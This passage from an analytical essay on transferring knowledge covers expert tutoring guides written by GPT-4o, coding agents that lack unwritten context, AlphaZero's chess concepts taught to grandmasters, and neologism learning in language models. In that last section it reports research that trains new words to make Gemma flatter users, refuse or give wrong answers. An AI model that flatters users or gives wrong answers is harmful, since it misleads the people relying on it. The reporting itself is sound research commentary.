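It's also unclear how much of the new guide came from expertise. The novice tutor in the cookie example praised the pupil's attempt too, and GPT-4o recommended a supportive tone even in the guide it wrote without any conversations. The interview guide may also have influenced the expert replies, because the teachers recorded an error, a strategy and an intention from it for each mistake. Cho and colleagues could have tested whether expertise mattered by giving the model only the novices' replies, or by swapping the "novice" and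 "expert" labels. If the resulting guides had worked as well, the experts' behaviour could not have been the reason the new guide worked.

### More caring, but perhaps no more useful

Most of the improvement over the interview guide was in caring. In the first test, the free-format guide raised caring by 0.448, human-sounding by 0.119 and usefulness by 0.170, and

(0.448 + 0.119 + 0.170) / 3 ≈ 0.246.

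The gain in usefulness narrowly missed statistical significance. Among novices, the free-format guide reduced the gap in caring by 0.818 more than the interview guide did, but the two guides did not differ significantly in usefulness. Cho and colleagues suggest that people found the second step easy to follow. About 60% of replies from novices given this guide began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of replies from those given the guide that GPT-4o wrote without conversations.

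Opening with praise may not help a pupil learn. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) classified "That's a good try!" as generic encouragement, which they considered a low-quality strategy. They ran a randomised trial with 783 tutors, about half of whom could use a tool that suggested replies based on the earlier interview method. Pupils of those tutors passed the short end-of-session test 66% of the time, compared with 62% for pupils of the other tutors. Among the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%. Tutors with the tool gave less generic encouragement and more often asked pupils to explain their reasoning. Pupils in both groups rated their tutors as about equally caring.

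The trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year mathematics scores, but it lasted only two months, and pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool. It tested the whole tool, so it doesn't show that generic praise does harm. Still, it measured what pupils learned, which nobody has yet done for GPT-4o's guides.

The tests by Cho and colleagues depend on GPT-4o's scores. To check these, eight people with experience of tutoring mathematics rated 40 of the replies from the first test. Their average ratings put the replies in a similar order to GPT-4o's scores (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order). The agreement was better for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). This is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a caring reply. But the 40 replies were of seven kinds, and an average of about six of each is too few to show whether GPT-4o's scores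 were biased towards one kind.

There is some reason to suspect that it did. With the free-format guide, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.675 higher than the experts' own, and by subtraction its replies without any guide scored about the same as the experts'. Yet the teachers who rated replies for Wang and colleagues had clearly preferred the experts' replies to GPT-4's. GPT-4o is a newer model, which may explain some of the difference, but Cho and colleagues had also changed the definition of usefulness, adding that a reply should lead pupils to correct themselves rather than give them the answer. The experts had not been writing for that standard. When one pupil worked out 15 − 6 as 11, an expert counted down six numbers from 15 to 9, which showed the pupil a method but also gave away the answer.

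The novices' success is hard to take at face value for the same reason. After reading one page and a few examples, they scored about as well as experienced teachers. Their scores probably reflect mostly the part of a good reply that someone can learn from a page.

### What the replications and controls settle

Grok 4 Fast, a model from another company, rescored the replies from both tests and gave similar results, so the findings don't depend on a GPT-4o bias toward its own style. They could still reflect a bias that language models share.

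Cho and colleagues then repeated the first test with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote its own guides, responded to the mistakes and scored the replies. The free-format guide again did better than the interview guide, but with these models it was not significantly better than the guide written without conversations. The advantage over the interview guide is therefore fairly robust, at least when models do the scoring, but the benefit of reading the experts' replies is less robust. Training may already have given newer models most of what they could learn from the 320 conversations. An older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, could not write a useful guide.

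With GPT-4o, guides based on one to three conversations led to replies with low and unstable scores, while guides based on many conversations consistently led to replies that scored above the experts'. Cho and colleagues conclude that the model learned how the experts make decisions and did not just copy their style. But a model would also need more than a few examples to pick up a style, so this result fits both explanations.

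They also tried advice that had nothing to do with these teachers. Tips for writing tutors did worse than the free-format guide, even after the researchers replaced the writing terms with mathematical ones. General tips on correcting students, from two American colleges, did about as well overall. The free-format guide scored higher than these tips on usefulness, by 0.404 and 0.603, but one of the tip sheets beat it on caring. (In a variant where GPT-4o could search all 420 of the conversations set aside for training, its guide beat both tip sheets overall.)

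This suggests that caring needs no special elicitation method, because a tip sheet can provide it. Caring was where the free-format guide most clearly improved on the interviews. Subtracting the published differences also suggests that the interview guide was more useful than either tip sheet, by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points. The interviews had apparently captured something about teaching mathematics that general advice lacked.

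They were also only one set of interviews, with four people, and another project might have produced a better guide. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, interviewed two experts at the engineering company Siemens about how to present the results of simulations. Both could state clear rules, such as checking first whether the simulation had settled on a stable answer, and drawing any quantity that had not settled as a dashed line. The researchers built the rules into an AI system and tested it on only five scenarios. Its output scored 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.85 for a similar system without the rules. These experts may have been unusually good at stating what they knew, since one already spent a lot of time explaining the software to users.

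### Reasons that never reached the code

Learning from behaviour works best when experts have made the same kind of decision many times and left a record of each. The tutoring data were close to ideal because they included hundreds of mistakes, each with a weaker and a stronger reply. Software teams also leave detailed records, but their code mostly shows what the developers chose, not what they rejected or why.

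Suppose a program waits two seconds before it sends each order to a supplier. A coding agent, an AI system that can edit and test programs by itself, is asked to make the program faster. It can see the delay, but not that the supplier's server loses orders that arrive too quickly. The developer who added the delay learned this in a phone call and never wrote it down. The developer made this decision only once, so the agent has no other examples from which to infer the reason.

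In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that this problem is common. They interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build agents for software work, and then surveyed 80. Interviewees described design reasons, past constraints and project conventions that only developers knew. One said that some knowledge passes only by word of mouth. People can ask a developer why the code looks as it does, but "the model has no way to ask". Giving the agent more of the code to read didn't solve this, and could make the important parts harder to pick out.

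The teams had three main responses, and the survey asked how effective each one was.

| Practice | Rated effective by |
|---|---|
| Write recurring knowledge down as reusable instructions for the agent | 83.8% |
| Have the agent stop and ask a person when it lacks necessary knowledge | 83.5% |
| Give the agent a little context at first and more as the task requires it | 73.1% |

These figures summarize opinions, and Lyu and colleagues did not measure whether the practices worked. All the participants build such agents, which may make them optimistic. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies, and 55 of the 80 survey responses came from a website that pays people to take part in studies. The interviews took place between February and May 2026, and the agents and how people use them have changed quickly since.

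### Writing it down, or having the agent ask

Many teams keep their instructions for agents in a text file alongside the code, often called AGENTS.md. The evidence that these files help is weaker than the survey suggests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested several coding agents and found that the files did not significantly improve the agents' performance, although the agents followed the instructions and tested their work more thoroughly. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that earlier work found efficiency gains but did not control for how the agents received the files.

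The survey and the experiments may both be right. A file that describes how the code is organised mostly repeats what a capable agent could find for itself. One sentence about the supplier's server would help more, but only on a task that involves the delay. A standard set of test problems may include few tasks that depend on such facts. The developer also has to realise that the fact needs writing down, and the curse of knowledge makes that less likely.

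*Mise en Place for Agentic Coding* (Zigler, 2026) describes an attempt to write this knowledge down before the agents start. At a five-hour programming contest, Zigler spent about two hours preparing ten documents, including his dictated thoughts on good teaching from his own experience in education. Four agents then built a classroom research tool of about 8,500 lines, which he did not have to restructure. This is one project by one person, with no comparison, and Zigler works for a company that sells tools to software teams.

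Some unwritten knowledge can still be recovered from the code. *PRAXIS* (2026) describes a system that has an agent practise development tasks in a company's code, records the business rules and conventions it discovers, and attaches each one to the part of the code where it applies, so that later agents see it when they reach that part. In the experiments, this worked better than giving agents powerful search tools. The method resembles learning from the tutors' replies and has the same limit. An agent would discover the reason for the two-second delay only if removing the delay made something fail in the practice environment, which might not happen because a simulated supplier might accept orders at any speed.

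The agent has to ask someone for a fact like that. Some of the teams that Lyu and colleagues studied set up their agents to pause instead of guessing, so that a developer can find the person who knows and pass on the answer. The agent can then learn things that left no trace in the code, but it first has to recognise that something is missing, as the beginners in Miyake and Norman's study had to. If it takes the delay for a careless mistake, it has no reason to ask about it.

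## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

GPT-4o could describe the tutors' habits in words that novices understood, because it had learned from human writing. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned without any human games or writing. It started with the rules and played against itself until it was stronger than any person. Nobody taught it human chess concepts, such as the idea that an exposed king is a weakness.

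Much of AlphaZero's chess knowledge matches human ideas. McGrath and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they could predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's internal activity. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for knowledge that doesn't match human ideas, then tried to teach it to four grandmasters.

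They picture knowledge as two overlapping circles, H for what people know and M for what machines know. The overlap contains the concepts that McGrath's team found. Outside it are H − M, which only people know, and M − H, which only machines know. Their example of M − H is a move that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. For a learner, M − H is a concept mismatch. A grandmaster can also know an idea well and still not see that it applies to the position in front of him. The circles can't show this, because each concept is either inside a circle or outside it.

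### Finding a direction in the network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The search procedure then uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations and chooses one line of play.

Each layer of the network turns a position into a list of numbers called activations. One layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 of them. The researchers represented a concept as a direction in the space of activations, given by a list of weights v, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation in a list z by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present.

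They had no labelled examples of unknown concepts, so they used AlphaZero's preferences instead. If a concept motivated its choice, the score should be higher along the line it chose than along a line it considered and rejected. They therefore looked for the weights that

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) at every step t,

where z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines. Minimising the sum makes most of the weights zero, so that v is sparse and leaves out irrelevant activity. (Taken literally, the conditions would allow every weight to be zero, so a working version has to require some positive margin.) For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

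Suppose a layer had only three activations, and subtracting a rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gave (2, 0, −2). Either a weight of 0.5 on the first activation or a weight of −0.5 on the third would meet a margin of 1. A second rejected line, with a difference of (2, 1, 1), rules out the weight on the third activation, which now gives −0.5, while the weight on the first still gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. Schut and colleagues also compared each chosen line with several rejected ones to narrow down the direction.

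To find advanced concepts, the researchers searched positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% of the points against the other.

### Teaching a weaker network first

Many of these directions would describe only one position. To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to a student network, an earlier and weaker version of AlphaZero. They collected positions, which they called prototypes, whose chosen lines satisfied the same inequalities. The student initially agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others.

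This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. For the concepts with reported results, the student improved much more after studying prototypes than after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the improvement didn't come just from copying a stronger player.

The researchers then checked whether each concept was new to people. They put positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network, and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. If h₁ to hₖ are the directions from human games and a₁ to aₖ those from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is

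min ‖v − (β₁h₁ + … + βₖhₖ)‖² − min ‖v − (γ₁a₁ + … + γₖaₖ)‖²,

where each minimum is over the coefficients β or γ. Each term measures how much of the concept is left over after the best attempt to rebuild it from one set of directions. If the human directions leave an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leave 0.3, the score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

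A positive score shows that human games express a concept less well than AlphaZero's do, but people may still have the concept. Grandmasters may understand some plans but rarely play them because they are too risky in timed games. The concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which may give AlphaZero's directions an advantage in rebuilding them.

### Four grandmasters and 52 puzzles

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the strongest players in the world. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first spent two hours solving puzzles, with four puzzles for each concept. They then had an hour to study the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and two more hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. A correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

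The researchers taught the concepts through puzzles, without naming or describing them or telling the players which puzzles belonged together. Chess coaches often teach with sets of puzzles on one theme. Using puzzles let the researchers avoid putting AlphaZero's concepts into words, which might have distorted them, but it also meant that nobody could check a player's idea of a concept against a definition.

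The preprint gives the results as percentages. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), adds the number of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
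| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

(For the fourth player, the journal prints 7 of 15 in the last phase, but both versions' percentages fit 7 of 16.)

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth improved by only one puzzle, and the first accounted for nearly half of the total gain. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The journal article reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which is too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so with these counts the standard error must be at least 0.3.

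Even so, luck is not a very good explanation for the improvement. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall on the ten concepts where they changed, eight or more would rise only about 5% of the time. But results from the same player are not independent, and the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and say statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

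### A bishop that takes two moves to reach e3

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5, where a black pawn can attack it by advancing from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. It is Black's turn, as it was after the grandmaster's move, and the position is the same except that the pawn is on h6.

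The difference decides whether White can afford to lose the queen a few moves later.

| Move | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Bishop to g5 | Pawn to h6, attacking the bishop |
| 10 | Bishop to e3 | Castles |
| 11 | Knight captures on d4 | Pawn recaptures |
| 12 | Queen captures the pawn on d4 | Knight to g4, opening a bishop's line to the queen |
| 13 | Pawn captures the knight | Bishop captures the queen |
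| 14 | Bishop captures the bishop | |

White has given up a queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. By the usual count, that is nine points for seven, a kind of trade chess players learn early to avoid. White is still better here because Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king vulnerable. If that pawn were still on h7, White would be losing.

A second puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later, in one line, sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to open the position. The grandmaster missed this plan too, and afterwards called one part of it "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new puzzles after seeing them.

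### Other reasons the scores could have risen

The study had no control group, and the players solved different puzzles before and after the teaching. The researchers split the puzzles at random, so neither set should be easier on average. But with four puzzles per concept, one or two easy ones could account for most of a gain in score.

The players may have learned something general about the test rather than any particular concept. The researchers had chosen positions where even two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so a player who had just seen a dozen solutions might conclude that the natural move was usually wrong. That player could then score better just by looking longer at strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility. They reasonably reply that players at this level already search for non-obvious ideas, but acknowledge that the size of the effect is unclear.

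For comparison, the researchers also trained the student network on random AlphaZero positions. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, but they could have made a similar one by showing each grandmaster AlphaZero's lines for only half of his concepts and then testing him on all of them. If he improved just as much on the concepts he hadn't studied, he had probably learned to distrust natural moves.

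The scoring also treated AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. This is a sensible standard because AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, but a player who found a different move nearly as good would get no credit. The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, and it would take many games to find out whether the lesson improved anyone's play.

### New concepts or new uses for old ones

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the grandmasters were missing a concept. Strong players often know an idea and notice it, but reject the move because they overlook something several moves later. Provoking a pawn move to weaken a king's defences is a standard idea. To see that it works here, a player has to calculate as far as the queen sacrifice and judge the result correctly, and AlphaZero calculates far better than people do. If this is the whole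 explanation, there may be little to teach, since people can't reproduce AlphaZero's search.

Schut and colleagues partly agree. They say the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against human chess principles, and suggest that AlphaZero has fewer fixed habits about which ideas suit which positions. They also concede that it may not be clear what the bishop and queen puzzles have in common. To interpret the concept behind these puzzles, they measured how it relates to concepts people had already labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Both are much too broad to lead a player to the bishop move.

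The evidence therefore fits a new combination of known concepts better than a wholly new concept. Such a combination would still be worth learning. A player who knows that a queen sacrifice can bring a long-term advantage, and that one pawn move may justify it, will examine lines he used to dismiss. On the selection account, every legal move was already available to him, and the examples changed which ones he took seriously.

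A concept with familiar parts may still contain something new. Schut and colleagues point out that describing a concept in existing words will make it sound like something people already know, and that a new concept may need a new word.

A different test could help separate these possibilities. Someone who has acquired a concept should be able to recognise where it applies and where it doesn't. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model could teach "superhuman chess concept 23" through examples and quizzes, then ask the learner to predict whether the concept is present in new positions. The grandmasters never had to do this. Every puzzle they saw was an example of one of their concepts, and they only had to find the move.

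### Learning from demonstrations, with a control group

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, ran a much larger test of teaching by example. Their 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network of links, each adding or subtracting points. Always taking the best immediate reward earned at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 and earn up to 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650.

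The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five successive generations of eight players. In half of the groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had learned the task by trial and error. People in later generations picked a player from the previous generation to learn from, knowing only the candidates' average scores. They watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them, and tried each network themselves. They got no written advice, and later had to solve new networks.

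Only one of the 600 people in the all-human control groups discovered the better strategy, so practice alone would not have produced the results in the groups that began with programs. In those groups, some people learned the strategy in the generation right after the programs. It survived to the end in nine of the 15 groups, where the last players had learned it from other people.

When Brinkmann and colleagues asked players to write down their strategy, about 30% to 50% of those in later generations of the mixed groups mentioned accepting losses. The others may have learned to accept losses without being able to put the strategy into words, or may not have learned it.

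The strategy was also easy to express. "Take small losses early to reach the big rewards" uses only ideas the participants already had, but they lacked a reason to try it. In pilot experiments, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves. The main experiment shows that people can learn strategies from a machine's example that they would almost never discover themselves, but it doesn't show that they can acquire an unfamiliar concept this way.

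### Putting a chess engine's plans into words

Other researchers have tried to explain machine strategies in words. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave 30 university students puzzles from a chess manual. Some puzzles came with no help, some with the manual's explanation, and some with an explanation that OpenAI's o3 had written from a chess engine's analysis. The researchers scored the final positions as a probability of winning. To test whether students had understood more than one line of play, the researchers also tried several replies by the opponent and followed the one that the student handled worst.

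| Help given | Score when the opponent tried several replies | Score on the main line only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| Manual's explanation | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Model's explanation | 0.513 | 0.604 |
| Best possible play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both explanations helped, and the model's worked better on the main line. When the opponent could vary the replies, though, the model's explanation closed about a quarter of the gap to best play, while the manual's closed about a third. Students may have been following the model's instructions without understanding the plan well enough to adapt it. They also had the explanation for the puzzle they were solving, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could use the idea later without help.

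Cui and colleagues also gave language models the names of the relevant chess concepts, such as "fork", an attack on two pieces at once. This made almost no difference to o3, which scored 0.611 with the names and 0.622 without. The engine's lines raised its score to 0.851. A weaker model gained more from the names than o3 did, but it too gained far more from the lines. People who already know a concept can use its name as a reminder to look for it, but they still have to work out which piece to move and what to do next.

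In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a stricter standard. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, he called a learning program "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned and measurably improve their own performance. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) turns this into a comparison between two groups:

effect of teaching = average score after studying the machine's explanations − average score after studying the examples alone.

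Both groups then answer new questions without the material. In this study, explanations written by language models were not enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a method of choosing which example to ask about next. The models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. The equivalent control for the grandmasters would have been another hour with the original puzzles but without AlphaZero's lines.

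A machine teacher's advice also has to be something its pupil can carry out. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) found that chess engines often recommend sequences of moves that most players can't handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, addressed this by training a model on human games to predict how a player of a given strength would continue. Their program then recommended the move with the best expected result for that player, even if a perfect player would choose another.

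In a test with 20 people over 600 games, this advice significantly improved the results of weaker and intermediate players, and did as well as a top engine's advice for strong ones. The players received it during games and didn't have to understand why a move was good. But the same prediction could help a teacher choose examples, because a plan that needs a queen sacrifice and five exact moves is a poor first lesson for someone who will get the second move wrong.

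## New words for concepts that people or language models lack

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts through puzzles, and none of the concepts had a name. Been Kim, who worked on that study, later co-wrote *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which argues that people will need names for such concepts. The paper proposes coining new words, or neologisms, both for human concepts that a machine should learn and for machine concepts that people lack.

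Hewitt and colleagues worry that familiar words hide differences between human and machine concepts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name makes it easy to overlook texts where the unit's activity wouldn't match a human reader's judgment. Hewitt and colleagues would label the concept sentiment_M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined yet.

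They also want new words to be about as general as ordinary ones. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, and "thing" is too vague to convey much. Descriptions of a neural network can fail in the same two ways. A full list of its calculations is too detailed to use, while saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too vague for predicting a move.

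### Adding one word to a frozen model

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary, or each piece of a longer word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds one embedding and changes nothing else:

1. Add a new word to the vocabulary, starting with the embedding of an existing word that has nothing to do with the concept.
2. Take ordinary questions and add a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't, usually the model's normal answer.
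3. Freeze the rest of the model and adjust only the new embedding, so that answers of the wanted kind become more likely.
4. Use the new word in ordinary prompts, alone or combined with other words.

In its simplest form, the third step looks for the embedding e that minimises the average of

−log P(wanted answer | question containing e).

The model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the new word out.

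In one early trial, researchers asked Gemma, an open model from Google, to guess a whole number from 1 to 9. It mostly chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a given target. Random guessing would have a 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ = 69% chance after ten guesses. A new word trained to make each answer differ from the previous one made the guesses much more varied.

In another trial, researchers tried to convey a model's concept to people. Gemma answered questions several times and scored its own answers out of 5, and the researchers trained a word, good_M, on the contrast between its highest and lowest scores. Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 when they asked for "extremely" good_M answers and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good_M ones. One "extremely not" good_M answer was a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe, which is consistent with Gemma's habit of scoring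 refusals low. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but only by reading the answers. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests a stricter test for such cases, in which people predict how the model would judge new answers.

### Seven new words and what the model said about them

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma. They used 700 questions with three answers each, and tested the words on 100 other questions. A stronger model scored flattery, refusals and wrong answers from 1 to 10. For each concept, they calculated

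gap closed = (score with the new word − normal score) / (score of the training answers − normal score).

Normal answers scored 1.6 for flattery, and the training answers scored 8.5. The new word closed 103% of that gap, so answers produced with it scored about 8.7.

They also asked Gemma 12 questions about what each word meant. Its training had included only examples of answers, not definitions. Another model condensed the replies for each word into one instruction, and the researchers put this instruction in the prompt in place of the new word, a check they call plug-in evaluation. They did the same with single-word synonyms that Gemma produced.

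| Concept | Normal answers | Training answers | Gap closed by new word | By Gemma's description | By its best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
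| Flattery | 1.6 | 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 1.3 | 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 | 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A model can get from examples to a usable description this way, but the description can pass the test and still be misleading. The training answers for the "wrong answer" word were meant to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. The description contained instructions to give a single random word or a string of random characters, truncate answers and misspell things. It closed 127% of the gap, presumably because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. A reader would expect nonsense and might not watch for plausible errors.

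### Asking for "a lack answer"

The oddest result came from an informal trial with the word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms, it claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack". They tried adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. The average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes

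(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65%

of the gap. Gemma's tiramisu recipe was reduced to little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that had never been given the new word. Its median answer fell from 37 sentences to four.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that reliably produces a behaviour in models but seems unrelated to that behaviour to people. Asking models for "a lack answer" made their answers shorter. Asking for "a record answer" left the length unchanged, so not every odd noun has this effect. The researchers relied on their own sense of what "lack" means to people, but a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should lack something, and keep it short. Giving people the same request and counting their sentences would show whether the synonym is machine-only.

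Some of the other synonyms may reflect the method more than the concept. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Asking for "an accurate answer" already closed 27% of the gap. The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Training changed these words' effects much more than it changed which words Gemma associated with them. The starting word doesn't explain the synonym "lack", which has no obvious connection with accuracy.

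Plug-in evaluation shows whether a description works on a model, not whether a person can learn from it. Gemma's account of the Greek origin was false, but it led to a word that worked. A sazen at least means the right thing to people who already have the idea, while "lack" may not mean brevity to any person.

### Whether existing words are enough

A critic could accept all these results and still think existing words are enough. Dictionaries define every word using other words, and people often learn something new by combining ideas they already have. If existing words can't describe a machine's concept, it is hard to see how a person could understand it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, but argue that it could be long and awkward. Houseboats and courthouses would be much harder to talk about if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned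 one.

The experiments give the critic a good deal of support. Except for the word for using "like", Gemma's descriptions worked about as well on average as the new words. Examples in the prompt could also replace the training, at least in stronger models. With ten examples, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap on average across five of the concepts, but Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%. Current models are stronger still, so some of the advantage of a trained word may just reflect the weakness of a small model.

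In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained a new word on definitions instead of examples. They took 20 paragraphs that defined "hallucinations" (confident false answers), replaced that term with the new word, and trained the new word to fit in its place. They then asked a small model 1,000 factual questions.

| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% |
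| Avoid the new word's behaviour | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% |
| Avoid "hallucinations", with all the definitions in the prompt | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% |
| Avoid "hallucinations" | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% |

The new word had almost the same effect as the definitions, and the plain English word on its own had a slightly larger one. All three mainly made the model answer less often. In a second experiment, on language teaching, the new word had one advantage over a prompt full of definitions: the model was better at following its other instructions, such as asking a follow-up question.

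But nearly all of these concepts already had English names. The researchers had produced the flattering answers, for example, by telling a model in English to flatter the user. Such tests can't show much about concepts that English lacks. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to testing one with a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference answer. English can define this property, but the definition doesn't tell anyone how to write such an answer. Gemma wrote one 28% of the time after seeing five examples and 67% of the time with the new word. This is the best evidence that a new word can convey something a short description leaves out. The word gives people control over the property without telling them what the answers have in common, though 63% of the answers also counted as short.

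### Compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, continues its training on new examples. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared fine-tuning with teaching new words to Mistral 7B, a small model, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They trained one word to prompt answers under 50 words and another to prompt answers suited to young schoolchildren. Each word required training 4,096 numbers, while fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the model, required training about 3.4 million.

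| Method | Average length of "short" answers | Gap closed, short | Gap closed, child-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 303 words | 0% | 0% |
| English instruction | 55 words | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 53 words | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 346 words | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 82 words | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The new words did better than fine-tuning, but the comparison is not strong. Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and did not search for the best settings for fine-tuning. Some of the fine-tuned model's answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, which explains why the average was 346 words while the median was 75.5. The comparison with the English instruction is more informative. The instruction needed no training, did about as well as the new words on length, and did clearly better on child-friendliness.

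When the researchers asked what the child-friendly word meant, the model sometimes invented words, such as "poornessily", which it defined as making things simple. They suspect the model was trying to write the new word and failed because the word had hardly ever appeared in the answers it was trained on.

Unlike an English word, a trained word can also be deleted after training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tied unwanted behaviour to a new word during fine-tuning and then deleted the word, which made it harder for users to bring the behaviour back by describing it.

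### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Another objection is that people and machines will converge on the same concepts anyway, so few new words will be needed. One reason to expect this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world favours certain concepts, and that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones if they learn about the same environment.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, begin with evidence that people's concepts already agree. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before hearing it, as the selection account would predict. Wentworth and Lorell then ask when one observer's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's.

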